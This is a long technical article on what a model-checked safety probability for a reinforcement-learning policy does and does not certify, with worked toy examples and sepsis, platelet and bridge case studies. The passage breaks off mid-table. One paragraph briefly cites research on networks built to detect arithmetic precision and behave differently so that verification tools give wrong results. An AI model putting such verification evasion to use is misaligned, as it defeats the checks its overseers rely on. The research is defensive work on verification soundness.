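# What a model-checked safety probability for a learned policy certifies

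## How a safety probability for a learned policy is computed

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is in a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random. It grew out of ordinary model checking, which *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) describes as an automated, systematic check of whether a finite-state model has a given formal property. The probabilistic version specifies how likely the model's steps are and returns a probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms to the 1980s, when the aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct, and describes later applications from airbags and pacemakers to wireless protocols. The established general-purpose tools are PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset.

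Researchers have since applied these tools to learned policies. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what it observes; here the rule is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by rewarding good outcomes of its actions. Penalizing collisions during training discourages them but guarantees no limit on how often they happen afterwards. Model checking can combine the trained network with a model of its surroundings and compute the probability that something unsafe occurs. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, did this for a network that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients. Two other papers titled after the same tool, *COOL-MC* (2026) on stocks of blood platelets and *COOL-MC* (2026) on the upkeep of a network of bridges, follow the same procedure.

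The result is a mathematical fact about the model. Whether it also holds for real patients or bridges depends on how well the model fits them. Katoen lists this dependence among the general drawbacks of model checking.

### Models, policies and properties

The model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For each state s and each action a available in s, a function Tr gives the probability Tr(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′, and these probabilities sum to 1. Labels such as "collision" or "goal" mark the states where those conditions hold. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any history that matters, such as the fuel already burnt or the last dose.

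An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so it has no single probability of failure. The user guide for Storm gives an example in which a query asks for the probability that a group of computers, modelled as an MDP, elects a leader within 40 steps. Storm returns an error because the query does not specify whether to compute the minimum or the maximum probability. The minimum, which corresponds to the least favourable choices, is 0.3828125.

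The simplest type of policy, a memoryless deterministic policy π, assigns one action to each state, or to each observation of a state. Applying π to the MDP gives a new transition function, Tr(s, π(s), s′), which leaves no choice of action, only the transition probabilities. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, called the *induced* Markov chain because the policy induces it. If the policy chooses actions at random, the chain weights each action's transitions by the probability of that action. Gross and Spieker (2024) describe this construction in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

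The safety requirement also needs a precise statement, usually in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A PCTL property has the form P∼p(ψ), where ψ describes a course of events, p is a threshold and ∼ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The operator ◇ means "eventually", so P≤0.01(◇ collision) requires that the probability of ever colliding be at most 1%. The operator U means "until", so P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the system reach the goal without a collision on the way. Adding a step limit can change "ever" to "within 40 steps". Storm can check whether such a property holds, or it can drop the threshold and compute the probability itself. The probability is more informative because it shows whether the property holds for any threshold.

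### A model small enough to solve by hand

Gross's sepsis paper contains a four-state example whose outcomes are survival and death. If we rename these outcomes safe and unsafe, we can write the whole model in three lines.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a0 | middle state (0.7) or safe (0.3) |
| Start | a1 | middle state (0.4) or unsafe (0.6) |
| Middle | a0 | safe (0.8) or unsafe (0.2) |

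The safe and unsafe states are absorbing: a run that enters one stays there.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced COOL-MC to connect trained policies with Storm. The tool takes the MDP, the policy and the property and builds the induced chain step by step.

1. Begin in the initial state and add it to the chain.
2. Translate the state into the form the network reads, run the network, and take the action it outputs.
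3. Find every next state that has a positive probability under that action, and copy those transitions with their probabilities.
4. Do the same for each next state that is new and still matters for the property.
5. When no such state remains, pass the chain and the property to Storm.

If a policy always chooses a0, the procedure begins at the start state and adds the middle state with probability 0.7 and the safe state with probability 0.3. It never explores the transitions for a1. From the middle state, it adds the safe state with probability 0.8 and the unsafe state with probability 0.2. It then stops, because neither the safe state nor the unsafe state leads to any other state.

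The last step is to solve a system of linear equations. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from state s. In the unsafe state itself x is 1, and in any state with no path to it x is 0. Everywhere else x(s) is the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. So x(middle) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and x(start) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14. The policy fails with probability 0.14, so it satisfies P≤0.15(◇ unsafe). A chain with a million states gives a million equations of the same form, which Storm solves numerically.

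A policy that starts with a1 has a much higher failure probability, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Because there is no choice of action in the middle state, 0.14 and 0.68 are the minimum and maximum over all policies. The MDP alone therefore gives only this range, and fixing the policy determines a single value within it. In the sepsis model, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 across all treatment policies. Gross computed 0.8751 for the trained network, which leaves a probability of death of 0.1249.

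### What the procedure needs from the network

COOL-MC only runs the network and reads its output, so the method doesn't depend on the number of layers or neurons, and nobody has to translate the weights into logic. The translation in step 2 can still be complicated. In the sepsis model, for example, each state is an integer that stands for a cluster of similar patient conditions, but the network expects 47 clinical measurements, so COOL-MC gives it the values at the centre of the cluster. If a network outputs an action that the model does not allow in that state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. In the toy model, COOL-MC would treat an output of a1 in the middle state as a0.

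COOL-MC can train the network in one environment and verify it in another, which is written in the PRISM language. Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. The computed probability always applies to the PRISM environment.

Building only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach saves a lot of work in some models and little in others. In a taxi-driving benchmark, the full MDP has 8,576 states and the induced chain has 252. In the sepsis model, all 717 states stay reachable, though the transitions drop from 112,821 to 35,045. For a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has some 119 million transitions. The induced chain had 29 million transitions and took 3,106 seconds to build and 226 to check. On a 12 × 12 grid, the check failed even for the induced chain.

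Counting how often the network picks a good action is easier than checking the induced chain, but unlike the chain, the count does not show whether the wrong actions affect the requirement. Gross's paper on weight-space programming, in which a large language model writes a small network's weights directly, gives the example of a taxi that must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. After a round of corrections, it picked an optimal action in 98.4% of the states, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A few wrong actions can make a policy fail if they occur in states that every run passes through, while many wrong actions in states it never visits have no effect.

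### Simulation, and the meaning of "exact"

Simulation gets at the same quantity by another route. Instead of solving equations, a program plays out many random runs of the policy in the model and counts how many end badly. The field calls this statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, describe what a sound version delivers: an interval of chosen width, produced by a procedure that captures the true value at least as often as its confidence level promises. One classical bound, due to Okamoto, gives the number of runs k that suffices for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

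k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs. In the toy model, that many runs would typically give an estimate close to 0.14, with an interval extending 0.01 on either side. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs. The 95% refers to the reliability of the estimation procedure, not the safety of the policy.

Okamoto's bound requires more runs than necessary, and Budde and colleagues recommend a tighter method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. They also found that many existing tools use textbook intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. Even so, simulation scales much better than solving the equations, because the required number of runs does not depend on the number of states and the program never has to hold the whole model in memory. It could handle the grid that Storm could not.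 Solving the equations copes much better with rare events, since a simulation estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless if the failure probability is one in ten thousand.

Both methods use the same table of transition probabilities. More simulation brings the estimate closer to 0.14, but that value still depends on the probabilities someone entered in the table.

This bears on the word "exact", which turns up often in the literature. Gross uses it to mark a contrast with earlier work on sepsis that had estimated the value of a treatment policy from patient records by statistical means. Such estimates, he points out, carry variance, while model checking provides exact probabilities. In one respect he is right. No sampling takes place between the transition probabilities and the answer, so the answer has no sampling error. (It may have a small rounding error. By default Storm works with floating-point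 numbers and gives the chance of rolling a one with a fair die as 0.1666666667; Storm's *Troubleshooting* page points users who want exact results to a setting that computes with fractions.)

But the sepsis model's transition probabilities are estimates from the records of about 17,000 patients. Their statistical uncertainty is not reflected in the final figure. If the true chance of harm from the middle state of the toy model were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the policy would fail with probability 0.21, but Storm, using 0.2, would still return 0.14. Gross cautions that policies verified on the sepsis model may not carry over to real clinical settings and that the benchmark is not meant to guide medical practice.

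### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the missing step a logical form. Their subject is machines that software controls in the physical world, and they separate two kinds of statement. An *abstract guarantee*, Ĝ, is a property of a model m together with the material that went into it, x, such as training data or calibration logs. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a falsifiable statement about a real system w in its actual surroundings e. In plainer terms, the first is a model-level guarantee and the second a real-world guarantee. An assumption A ranges over all four at once and connects them:

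(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

For the toy policy, Ĝ is the statement that the induced chain reaches the unsafe state with probability at most 0.15, which Storm can establish. G is the statement that the deployed system ends up unsafe with probability at most 0.15. Inferring G from Ĝ requires the assumption A and reasons to believe it. If the other entries in the table are right, it is enough to assume that harm follows the middle state at most 21% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.21 is below 0.15. This assumption is easier to defend than a perfect match between the model and the deployed system, and it supports the same conclusion.

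If A is false, the real system could be safer than the model or much more dangerous, and neither the implication nor the computation establishes which.

Li and colleagues, who collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, also require that an assumption be something that could turn out false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, since no observation would count against it. For a model-checked safety probability, A breaks down into claims that do qualify:

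- The policy, the property and the starting point in the computation are those of the deployed system.
- The transition probabilities come from a source that fits the conditions of deployment.
- The errors left in those probabilities, compounded over a whole run, are too small to overturn the result.
- Neither the grouping of continuous quantities into finitely many states nor the solver's arithmetic has made the number look better than it should.
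- The model includes every state, outcome and cause that could lead to the unsafe event.
- Data from the real system agree with the model to a stated degree.

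## Checking which policy, property and starting point the number covers

The policy, property and starting point in the computation have to match those of the deployed system. The policy is the easiest to get wrong, because the same network weights can produce different actions in the two settings.

### When the deployed policy samples its actions

Many trained networks output a probability for every action instead of a single action. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention several uses for such policies, including handling incomplete observations and opponents. To run such a policy, software either draws an action at random according to the probabilities or takes the most likely one. COOL-MC originally always took the most likely action, and Gross and Spieker call the resulting safety probability a deterministic safety estimate.

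Suppose that in the start state of the toy model the network gives a0 a probability of 0.9 and a1 a probability of 0.1. The most likely action is a0, so the deterministic estimate is 0.14. If the deployed system samples, one run in ten begins with a1, which fails with probability 0.68, and the failure probability becomes

0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.194.

The sampling policy violates the requirement P≤0.15(◇ unsafe), although the deterministic estimate satisfied it. The estimate can also be too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the sampling policy's failure probability. With probabilities of 0.4 for a0 and 0.6 for a1, the estimate is 0.68, but the sampling policy fails with probability 0.464.

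Gross and Spieker's 2024 method checks the sampling policy itself. It follows every action with positive probability and builds the weighted chain that the policy induces. In the toy model, the start state leads to the middle state with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, to the safe state with probability 0.27 and to the unsafe state with probability 0.06. Storm then solves this chain in the usual way.

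They compared three calculations on small abstractions of video games and on a grid with moving obstacles. One used only the policy's most likely action, one used the sampling policy, and one used the whole MDP with no policy.

| Query | Most likely action | Sampling policy | No policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: ever cross the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
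| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

Sampling made no visible difference in two of these games, but in Crazy Climber it raised the probability of a collision from 0 to 1. The missing time limit probably explains the jump. A policy that picks a fatal action with probability 0.001 at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and no chance of surviving indefinitely.

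Checking the sampling policy also takes more computation. For Avoidance, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 1,325 seconds. Networks of this kind usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the policy can reach every state reachable in the MDP, and building only the reachable part saves little.

The sepsis result covers the policy that takes the network's most likely action in each state. Gross trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, which produces action probabilities, so a policy could also sample its actions from them. The verified probability of death, 0.1249, is the lowest that any policy in that model can achieve, so sampling could only leave it unchanged or raise it, to at most 0.367.

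*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) later extended the method to policies that run as small quantum circuits, where measurement makes the action random and hardware errors shift the probabilities. Most types of error made the policies worse, but in a skiing task, a small amount of one type, amplitude damping, raised the probability of reaching the goal from 0.437 to well above an ordinary network's 0.45. The computed probabilities are exact only for the error model used in the calculation, and the errors of a real quantum device are not fully known.

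The policy is harder to specify when a large language model chooses the actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state in a prompt, send it to the model and parse the reply into an action. Language models normally sample their words, and Ollama, the program that ran the models, gave no access to the sampling probabilities. The researchers therefore fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. Their results hold for those seeds and don't cover a deployed system that draws a new seed for every call. The prompt wording and the parser are also part of the policy, so changing either requires a new check.

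### Random choices and open choices

Sampling by the policy is random in a known way. Other choices have no known probabilities, for instance those of a human operator or another driver, and the modeller can leave them open. The checker then reports a best or a worst case. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worst case for a safety property φ in a model M is

P^min(s, h) = min over π of P(s, h),

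where P(s, h) is the probability that policy π satisfies φ from state s within h steps.

If an operator picks the first action in the toy model, the failure probability lies between 0.14 and 0.68. Giving each action even odds yields 0.41, but this is an assumption about the operator. An operator who always picks a1 fails with probability 0.68.

The opposite mistake is to treat the policy's own sampling of actions as an open choice. This gives valid bounds, but they can be too loose to be useful. In Gross and Spieker's comparison, the whole-MDP result is 1.0 for every query, including the Freeway crossing, where the trained policy succeeds 70% of the time.

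A model can still contain open choices after the policy is fixed. If it includes another driver whose behaviour is unspecified, the model is still an MDP, and the result is still a minimum or maximum probability. The relevant figure for a safety claim is the maximum failure probability, because the true probability cannot exceed it in the model, however the other driver behaves.

Sometimes it helps to leave the policy's choice of action open on purpose. The original 2022 *COOL-MC* paper considers a taxi without an exact fuel gauge. The tool groups fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 and allows any action the network would take at one of them. The result is a range that covers any gauge reading in the group.

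### Fallbacks, filters and memory

There is often more software between the network's output and the action. COOL-MC, for example, replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. In the platelet model, a blood bank may order k units only if its stock plus k is at most 30. The actions are named pr0 to pr30, so an order of zero comes first. If the network outputs an order of 14 with 20 units in stock, the rule changes it to no order. A real ordering system might instead trim the order to 10, or reject it and alert staff. These are all different policies, even though they use the same network weights.

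In the language-model study, the prompt for a stock-trading task states a different rule, that any illegal choice counts as HOLD. The alphabetical rule would turn an illegal SELL into BUY whenever the trader had enough money. Someone judging a safety probability should ask how often the fallback was used in reachable states, because the choice of rule doesn't matter if it was never used.

Safety filters, also called shields, cause a similar mismatch. During the sepsis network's training, a filter replaced any suboptimal action with a random optimal one. The verification then ran the network without the filter, which is right if the hospital would also run it without one. In that case, figures from the filtered training runs would not describe the network the hospital uses. In the toy model, the 0.9/0.1 policy has a failure probability of 0.14 with a filter that blocks a1 and 0.194 without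 it.

COOL-MC also assumes that the policy is memoryless. This assumption fails for a language-model agent that keeps its earlier steps in the conversation, and for a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The standard remedy is to add the relevant history to the state, which increases the number of states and transitions.

Memory can also enter through an input. The total fluid dose over the previous four hours was the sepsis network's most important input in 93.4% of states. In the verification, this value comes from the centre of the patient cluster, but at a bedside it would be the dose the patient had received, often on the network's advice. The deployed network would then respond to its previous decision in a way the verified chain does not include. Gross warns that the policy could fail where the model's link between past doses and the patient's condition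 does not hold.

### Rounding and retraining

Even a policy that always takes the most likely action can behave differently on different machines. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that on fast hardware this order depends on the shape of the calculation, for example how many requests are processed at once. When two actions have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the policy takes.

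*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared language models' outputs across 12 settings that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs differed between settings even though the models always chose the most likely next word. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in the top word's probability almost vanished. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites reinforcement learning experiments in which two programs ran the same weights and sometimes chose different words.

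These studies concern large language models, and a small control network running in 32-bit arithmetic should have far fewer near-ties. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that someone could exploit the effect deliberately. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verification tool they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Those tools analyse the network's output mathematically. COOL-MC runs the network, so its result includes the effects of rounding, but only on the machine used for the check.

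A finite chain makes this fairly easy to test, because building it already produces a complete table of reachable states and actions. An engineer can run the policy on the same states on the deployment hardware and compare the actions. If batch sizes vary in service, a more cautious option is to find the states where the top two action scores are nearly equal, allow both actions there and report the worst case.

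Any later change to the weights makes a new policy, so the check has to be run again after retraining, fine-tuning or compressing a network. The size of the change is a poor guide to its effect. The platelet study, *COOL-MC*, tried two interventions on a policy that runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which affected 11.8% of the reachable states, only lowered the probability to 0.0287. Removing one input, the amount of the freshest stock, raised the probability more than elevenfold. In the taxi example, a round of corrections broke the fuel requirement, and Gross restored it with one more round of edits guided by the model checker.

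### What the property counts

The platelet figure of 0.029 covers 200 steps, or 100 days, because the model uses one step each day for the order and one for the demand. Each additional 25 steps raises the probability by about 11% of its value. If the risk per day stays roughly constant, the probability of a stockout is about 10% over a year. Over unlimited time it would be 1, provided a stockout stays possible from every state the policy can reach.

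Bacci and Parker's bounds cover much shorter periods. For a car that follows another at a set distance, their tightest bound on the probability of a crash within seven steps is 0.031. Their horizons were typically the longest they could check in three hours of computing. Such a bound can support a claim about the next few moments, but not about a whole journey.

A property can also leave out what happens after its goal is reached. Gross checked six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1. When he extended the task to three jobs, two of the six completed the third with probability 0. The two-job property could not reveal this fault because it covers nothing after the second job. Two of the six also failed the fuel requirement with probability 1.

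If an "until" probability such as P(¬collision U goal) is 0.9, the remaining 0.1 can include runs that neither collide nor reach the goal, so the probability of a collision is not necessarily 0.1.

The labels determine which states count as unsafe, and they may not match the harm that people care about. In the platelet model, the label "empty" means that total stock is zero. Suppose the bank holds 10 units, has 14 on order and faces demand for 12. Two units of demand go unmet, or eight real platelet pools, since each model unit stands for four. The order arrives overnight and brings the stock to 14. The model never enters an "empty" state, so this shortage does not count towards the 0.029. The training reward penalized unmet demand, but the property does not measure it.

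In the sepsis model, "died" means death within 90 days, so serious harm that a patient survives does not count. Gross also labelled states of severe organ failure, defined as the top quarter of a standard score. The highest probability of survival that any policy can achieve is 0.8751, but it falls to 0.4667 if the patient must also never enter one of those states.

### Where a run begins

One chain can have several correct failure probabilities, depending on the starting point. For example, the toy policy that always chooses a0 fails with probability 0.14 from the start state and 0.2 from the middle state.

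| Starting point | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Always the start state | 0.14 |
| Half the runs from each state | 0.17 |
| The worse of the two | 0.20 |

The sepsis model's probability of death, 0.1249, is an average over all arriving patients. The model starts in an artificial state that leads to each patient state as often as such patients arrived in the records. The risk for a particular patient may be much lower or much higher. The average also depends on the mix of starting states. If 80% of the toy runs began in the middle state, the average would rise from 0.17 to 0.188 with the same policy and transition probabilities. A hospital that admits sicker patients would see a similar shift.

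Bacci and Parker instead require the bound to hold for every starting point in a region. In the car example, the region covers gaps of 3 to 10 metres and speeds of 26 to 32 metres per second. The bound holds even for the worst starting point in that region, but it gives no assurance for a starting gap of 2 metres.

A probability computed from a single fixed start can miss regions where the policy is riskier. In the 2022 *COOL-MC* paper, an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake falls into the water with probability 0.18 from the usual start. From one cell further along its route, the chance of reaching the goal is only 0.76. Storm can return the probability for each state, so a report can include the average and worst probabilities across starts with little extra work.

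### The questions to ask, in order

The questions about the policy come first, because a figure for the wrong policy has to be computed again whatever the property.

1. Which file of weights did the checker run, and has anyone changed the weights since?
2. Does the deployed system sample its actions or take the most likely one, and did the checker do the same?
3. What stands between the network's output and the action (a prompt, a parser, a fallback rule, a filter), and was the checked version identical?
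4. Does the policy use any information about the past that the model's state leaves out?
5. Does the deployment hardware produce the same action in every reachable state?
6. Did the model leave any choice open, and if so, is the figure a best case or a worst case?
7. How long is the time limit in hours or days, and how long will the system run?
8. Which states carry the unsafe label, and can the harm occur without the model entering one of them?
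9. Does the figure apply to one starting state, to an average over a stated mix, or to the worst start in a stated region?

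## Tracing where the model's transition probabilities come from

Once the policy, property and starting point match the deployed system, the result depends on the table of transition probabilities. Someone either chose those probabilities or estimated them from data. Gross's 2026 platelet and sepsis studies provide one example of each, and both use the same tool to check their models.

### A hand-built model of platelet demand

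Platelets keep for about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many throws some away, and one that orders too few may run out. Most of the model in the platelet study, *COOL-MC*, is bookkeeping. The bank issues its oldest stock first, discards what has expired and receives each order the next morning. Only the daily demand is random. Gross assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, with an average λ that depends on the day of the week. He cuts the distribution off at 20 units and rescales it:

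P(demand = k) = (λᵏ / k!) / (λ⁰/0! + λ¹/1! + … + λ²⁰/20!), for k = 0, …, 20

One unit stands for four platelet pools, and a pool is one patient's transfusion.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand (units) | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

These seven averages, the formula and the cut-off determine every probability in the model, which has 20 million transitions. Gross took the averages, which add up to 144 pools a week, from Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk (2007), in *Blood Platelet Production*, who had modelled a Dutch regional blood bank.

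The trained policy's 2.9% probability of a stockout within 200 steps depends on this demand formula, as does its 1.1% probability of filling the store completely, which risks waste. Under the best possible policy in the same model, the probability of a stockout is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The averages have a real source, but the Poisson shape of the distribution is an assumption. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so choosing the average also fixes how much demand varies. Because Gross applies the formula to units of four pools, Wednesday's demand has an average of 32 pools and a standard deviation of 11.3. Applied to single pools, the same formula would give a standard deviation of 5.7. The standard deviation of real demand might be close to either value, or higher than both if single patients often need several pools. The spread matters because about half of the stockout probability,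 0.015 of the 0.029, comes from runs in which stock stayed at five units or more until one day's demand emptied the store.

The cut-off has little effect on the trained policy's result. Without it, demand would exceed 20 units on about one Wednesday in 10,000, which could add less than 0.2 percentage points to the 2.9%. This conclusion doesn't extend to the best policy's 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, because no blood bank has records long enough to support a probability that small.

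Haijema and colleagues wanted a simple ordering rule that keeps shortages and waste low. They distinguished patients who need young platelets from those who can take platelets of any age, while Gross's model has a single stream of demand. *Simulation and OR (Operations Research) in Combination for Practical Optimization* (van Dijk, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2005) groups the pools in fours because the full-size problem was too large to solve. It then returns to the full-size problem to tune the rule by simulation, and tests the rule with several blood types and an uncertain supply. *Blood platelet production with breaks* extends the approach to interruptions at Easter and Christmas, whereas Gross's model repeats the same ordinary week forever. A simplified model can rank ordering rules correctly even if its shortage probabilities are wrong, so its success in finding a good rule only weakly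 supports the 2.9%.

A hand-built model makes its assumptions easy to find. A blood bank could compare the seven averages with its own records in an afternoon, replace the averages and run the model check again.

The bridge study, *COOL-MC*, uses less data. It rates each bridge from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Gross took the deterioration probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier model of stay cables and constructed the others himself. The bridges start in condition 7, 8 or 9, and a neglected bridge gets worse by at most one level a year, so it can fail only after passing through conditions 3, 2 and 1, where the probabilities are Gross's own. He urges caution in interpreting the absolute figures, including a failure probability of 3.5% over 20 years.

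### From patient records to a table of probabilities

The sepsis model was built from far more data. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) introduced it in *ICU-Sepsis* as a benchmark for reinforcement learning algorithms. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, about 17,000 of whom had sepsis, and largely followed a procedure that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

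1. Divide each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks and describe each block by 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses.
2. Group similar blocks into clusters. Together with the end states, this gives 716 states, or 717 with Gross's artificial starting state. (Clustering is a form of abstraction, with errors of its own.)
3. Sort the doses of fluids and of blood-pressure drugs into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations, or actions.
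4. For each state s and action a, count how often the action occurred, C(s, a), and how often each next state s′ followed, C(s, a, s′).
5. Keep an action in a state only if it occurred there about 20 times or more, and use the observed frequency as its transition probability: p(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a).
6. Give every rarer action the average of the transition probabilities of the actions kept in that state.

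The records of 17,000 patients provide little data for each combination of state and action. An average stay has 13.27 blocks, so the records contain about 226,000 blocks. Spread evenly over 716 states and 25 actions, that is about 13 blocks per combination, which is below the threshold. The actual counts are uneven because doctors use some doses often and others hardly ever. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), which also used clustered states, reports sparse combinations too. It also mentions errors from missing treatment records. When a record is missing, the block counts as a lower dose, and its outcome is attributed to the wrong action.

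The records also reflect how hospitals treated sepsis between 2001 and 2012. Gross notes that later changes in clinical standards may make the policies less relevant.

### Why random treatment does as well as the doctors

Choudhary and colleagues computed survival in the model for several ways of choosing treatments, and Gross added the worst case.

| Treatment | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
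| Worst policy in the model | 0.633 |
| Random choice among all 25 actions | 0.78 |
| Doctors' choices, as estimated from the records | 0.78 |
| Best policy in the model | 0.875 |
| Actual patients in the records | 0.77 |

The doctors' estimated policy nearly reproduces the real survival rate, but its simulated stays are too short, averaging 9.22 blocks instead of 13.27.

The result for random treatment looks absurd, since choosing doses at random in a real hospital would presumably kill many patients. But trained doctors made few poor decisions, so the records contain few examples of really bad treatment, and the threshold removes most of those. If two common doses in some state lead to death with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, the model assigns 0.2 to every rare dose, including any that doctors avoided because they knew it was dangerous. In a state with only one common dose, all 25 doses get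 identical outcomes, so they all count as optimal in the model.

Choudhary and colleagues say openly that they regard the rare actions as forbidden and use the average so that software that expects 25 actions in every state will still run. This is sensible for a benchmark because it avoids inventing outcomes, but in a safety check it removes the hazard that the check should look for. The worst case of 0.633 doesn't capture that hazard either. An average can never be worse than the worst of the common doses, so 0.633 is the worst result from treatments that doctors regularly gave.

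It isn't clear how Gross's version handles the rare doses. The paper assumes that all 25 actions are available in every state, but the full model has only 112,821 transitions, about six per state-action pair. The actions that the trained policy chooses have nearly 50 each. Those numbers fit a model that omits the rare doses, in which case COOL-MC would replace a rare dose with the first available action. Either way, the survival probability doesn't reflect what a rare dose would do to a patient. The benchmark comes with a list of the common actions in each state, so anyone with the trained network can count how often it chooses an action not on the list.

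### What four decimal places leave out

Suppose the doctors had followed the trained policy for all 17,000 patients, and the patients had survived at the rate Gross computed, 0.8751. The 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would still run from about 0.870 to 0.880, so even the third decimal place would be uncertain. The real records are much less informative, because the doctors followed their own judgement and only some of their choices matched the policy's.

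The uncertainty is much larger for individual entries in the table. If 2 of 20 patients died after a certain action, the model uses a risk of 10%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If none of the 20 died, the model uses a risk of zero and the transition disappears from the chain, even though the data would be compatible with a risk of up to 17%.

Twenty records is the minimum for an action, and many common actions have far more. The policy's actions lead to nearly 50 different next states on average, so many of these actions must have occurred more than 20 times. But each action's records are spread over those next states, so many single transitions may depend on one or two patients.

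This uncertainty remains when the equations are solved exactly, but the solution doesn't show it. Two hospitals with slightly different patients would get different tables and therefore different survival probabilities, even though each probability would be exact for its own table. The benchmark's main tables list the probabilities without the counts, so an analyst who wants to compute intervals has to request access to MIMIC-III and rebuild the model.

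Choudhary and colleagues repeated the clustering with 30 random seeds and found no significant differences between the resulting models. All 30 runs used the same patients, however, so the test does not show how much the result would change with a different 17,000 patients.

Sampling errors in different parts of the table partly cancel out, but they can also bias the result. Suppose that failure requires an event with a true probability of 0.2 to happen twice in a row, so the true failure probability is 0.04. If an analyst estimates the 0.2 from 20 cases and squares the estimate, the result will average 0.048, because squaring magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, by Mannor, Simester and colleagues, analyses this kind of bias and the random scatter for Markov models estimated from data. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value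 Function Estimates* gives approximate formulas for both and uses them to derive confidence intervals, with the customer records of a mail-order catalogue firm as a test case. The formulas apply to rewards that count for less the later they arrive, so they would need adapting to a survival probability.

### Choosing and grading a policy on the same estimates

Sampling error becomes more serious when the same estimates determine the policy. Suppose the middle state of the toy model offered five treatments instead of one. Each has a true risk of 0.2, and the records contain 20 patients for each. The five estimated risks will scatter around 0.2, and the lowest will be about 0.10 on average. A policy trained to avoid failure picks the treatment with the lowest estimate. Storm then multiplies that estimate by 0.7, the probability of reaching the middle state, and returns a failure probability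 of about 0.07 on average, when the true probability is 0.14.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It follows from a simple inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states for a set of random scores Xₐ, one for each action a:

E[maxₐ Xₐ] ≥ maxₐ E[Xₐ]

On average, the highest score is at least as high as the best action's true score, because an action is more likely to rank first if its score is too high by chance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result for costs. If a decision minimises the average cost in a data set, that average tends to understate its cost on new data.

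Gross's procedure is very susceptible to this effect. Storm first computed the best policy for the estimated model. Gross trained the network to imitate that policy, then trained it further behind the filter that allowed only optimal actions. Storm then checked the network on the same model. The result matched the model's maximum, which confirms that the network reproduces an optimal policy for the model. It isn't independent evidence that the treatments work, because Storm evaluated the policy with the same table, including the errors that made some treatments look good.

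An experiment by Choudhary and colleagues suggests how large the bias can be. They built a second model with a lower threshold, keeping every action that occurred at least about five times, as Komorowski's group had.

| Treatment | Survival, threshold 20 | Survival, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
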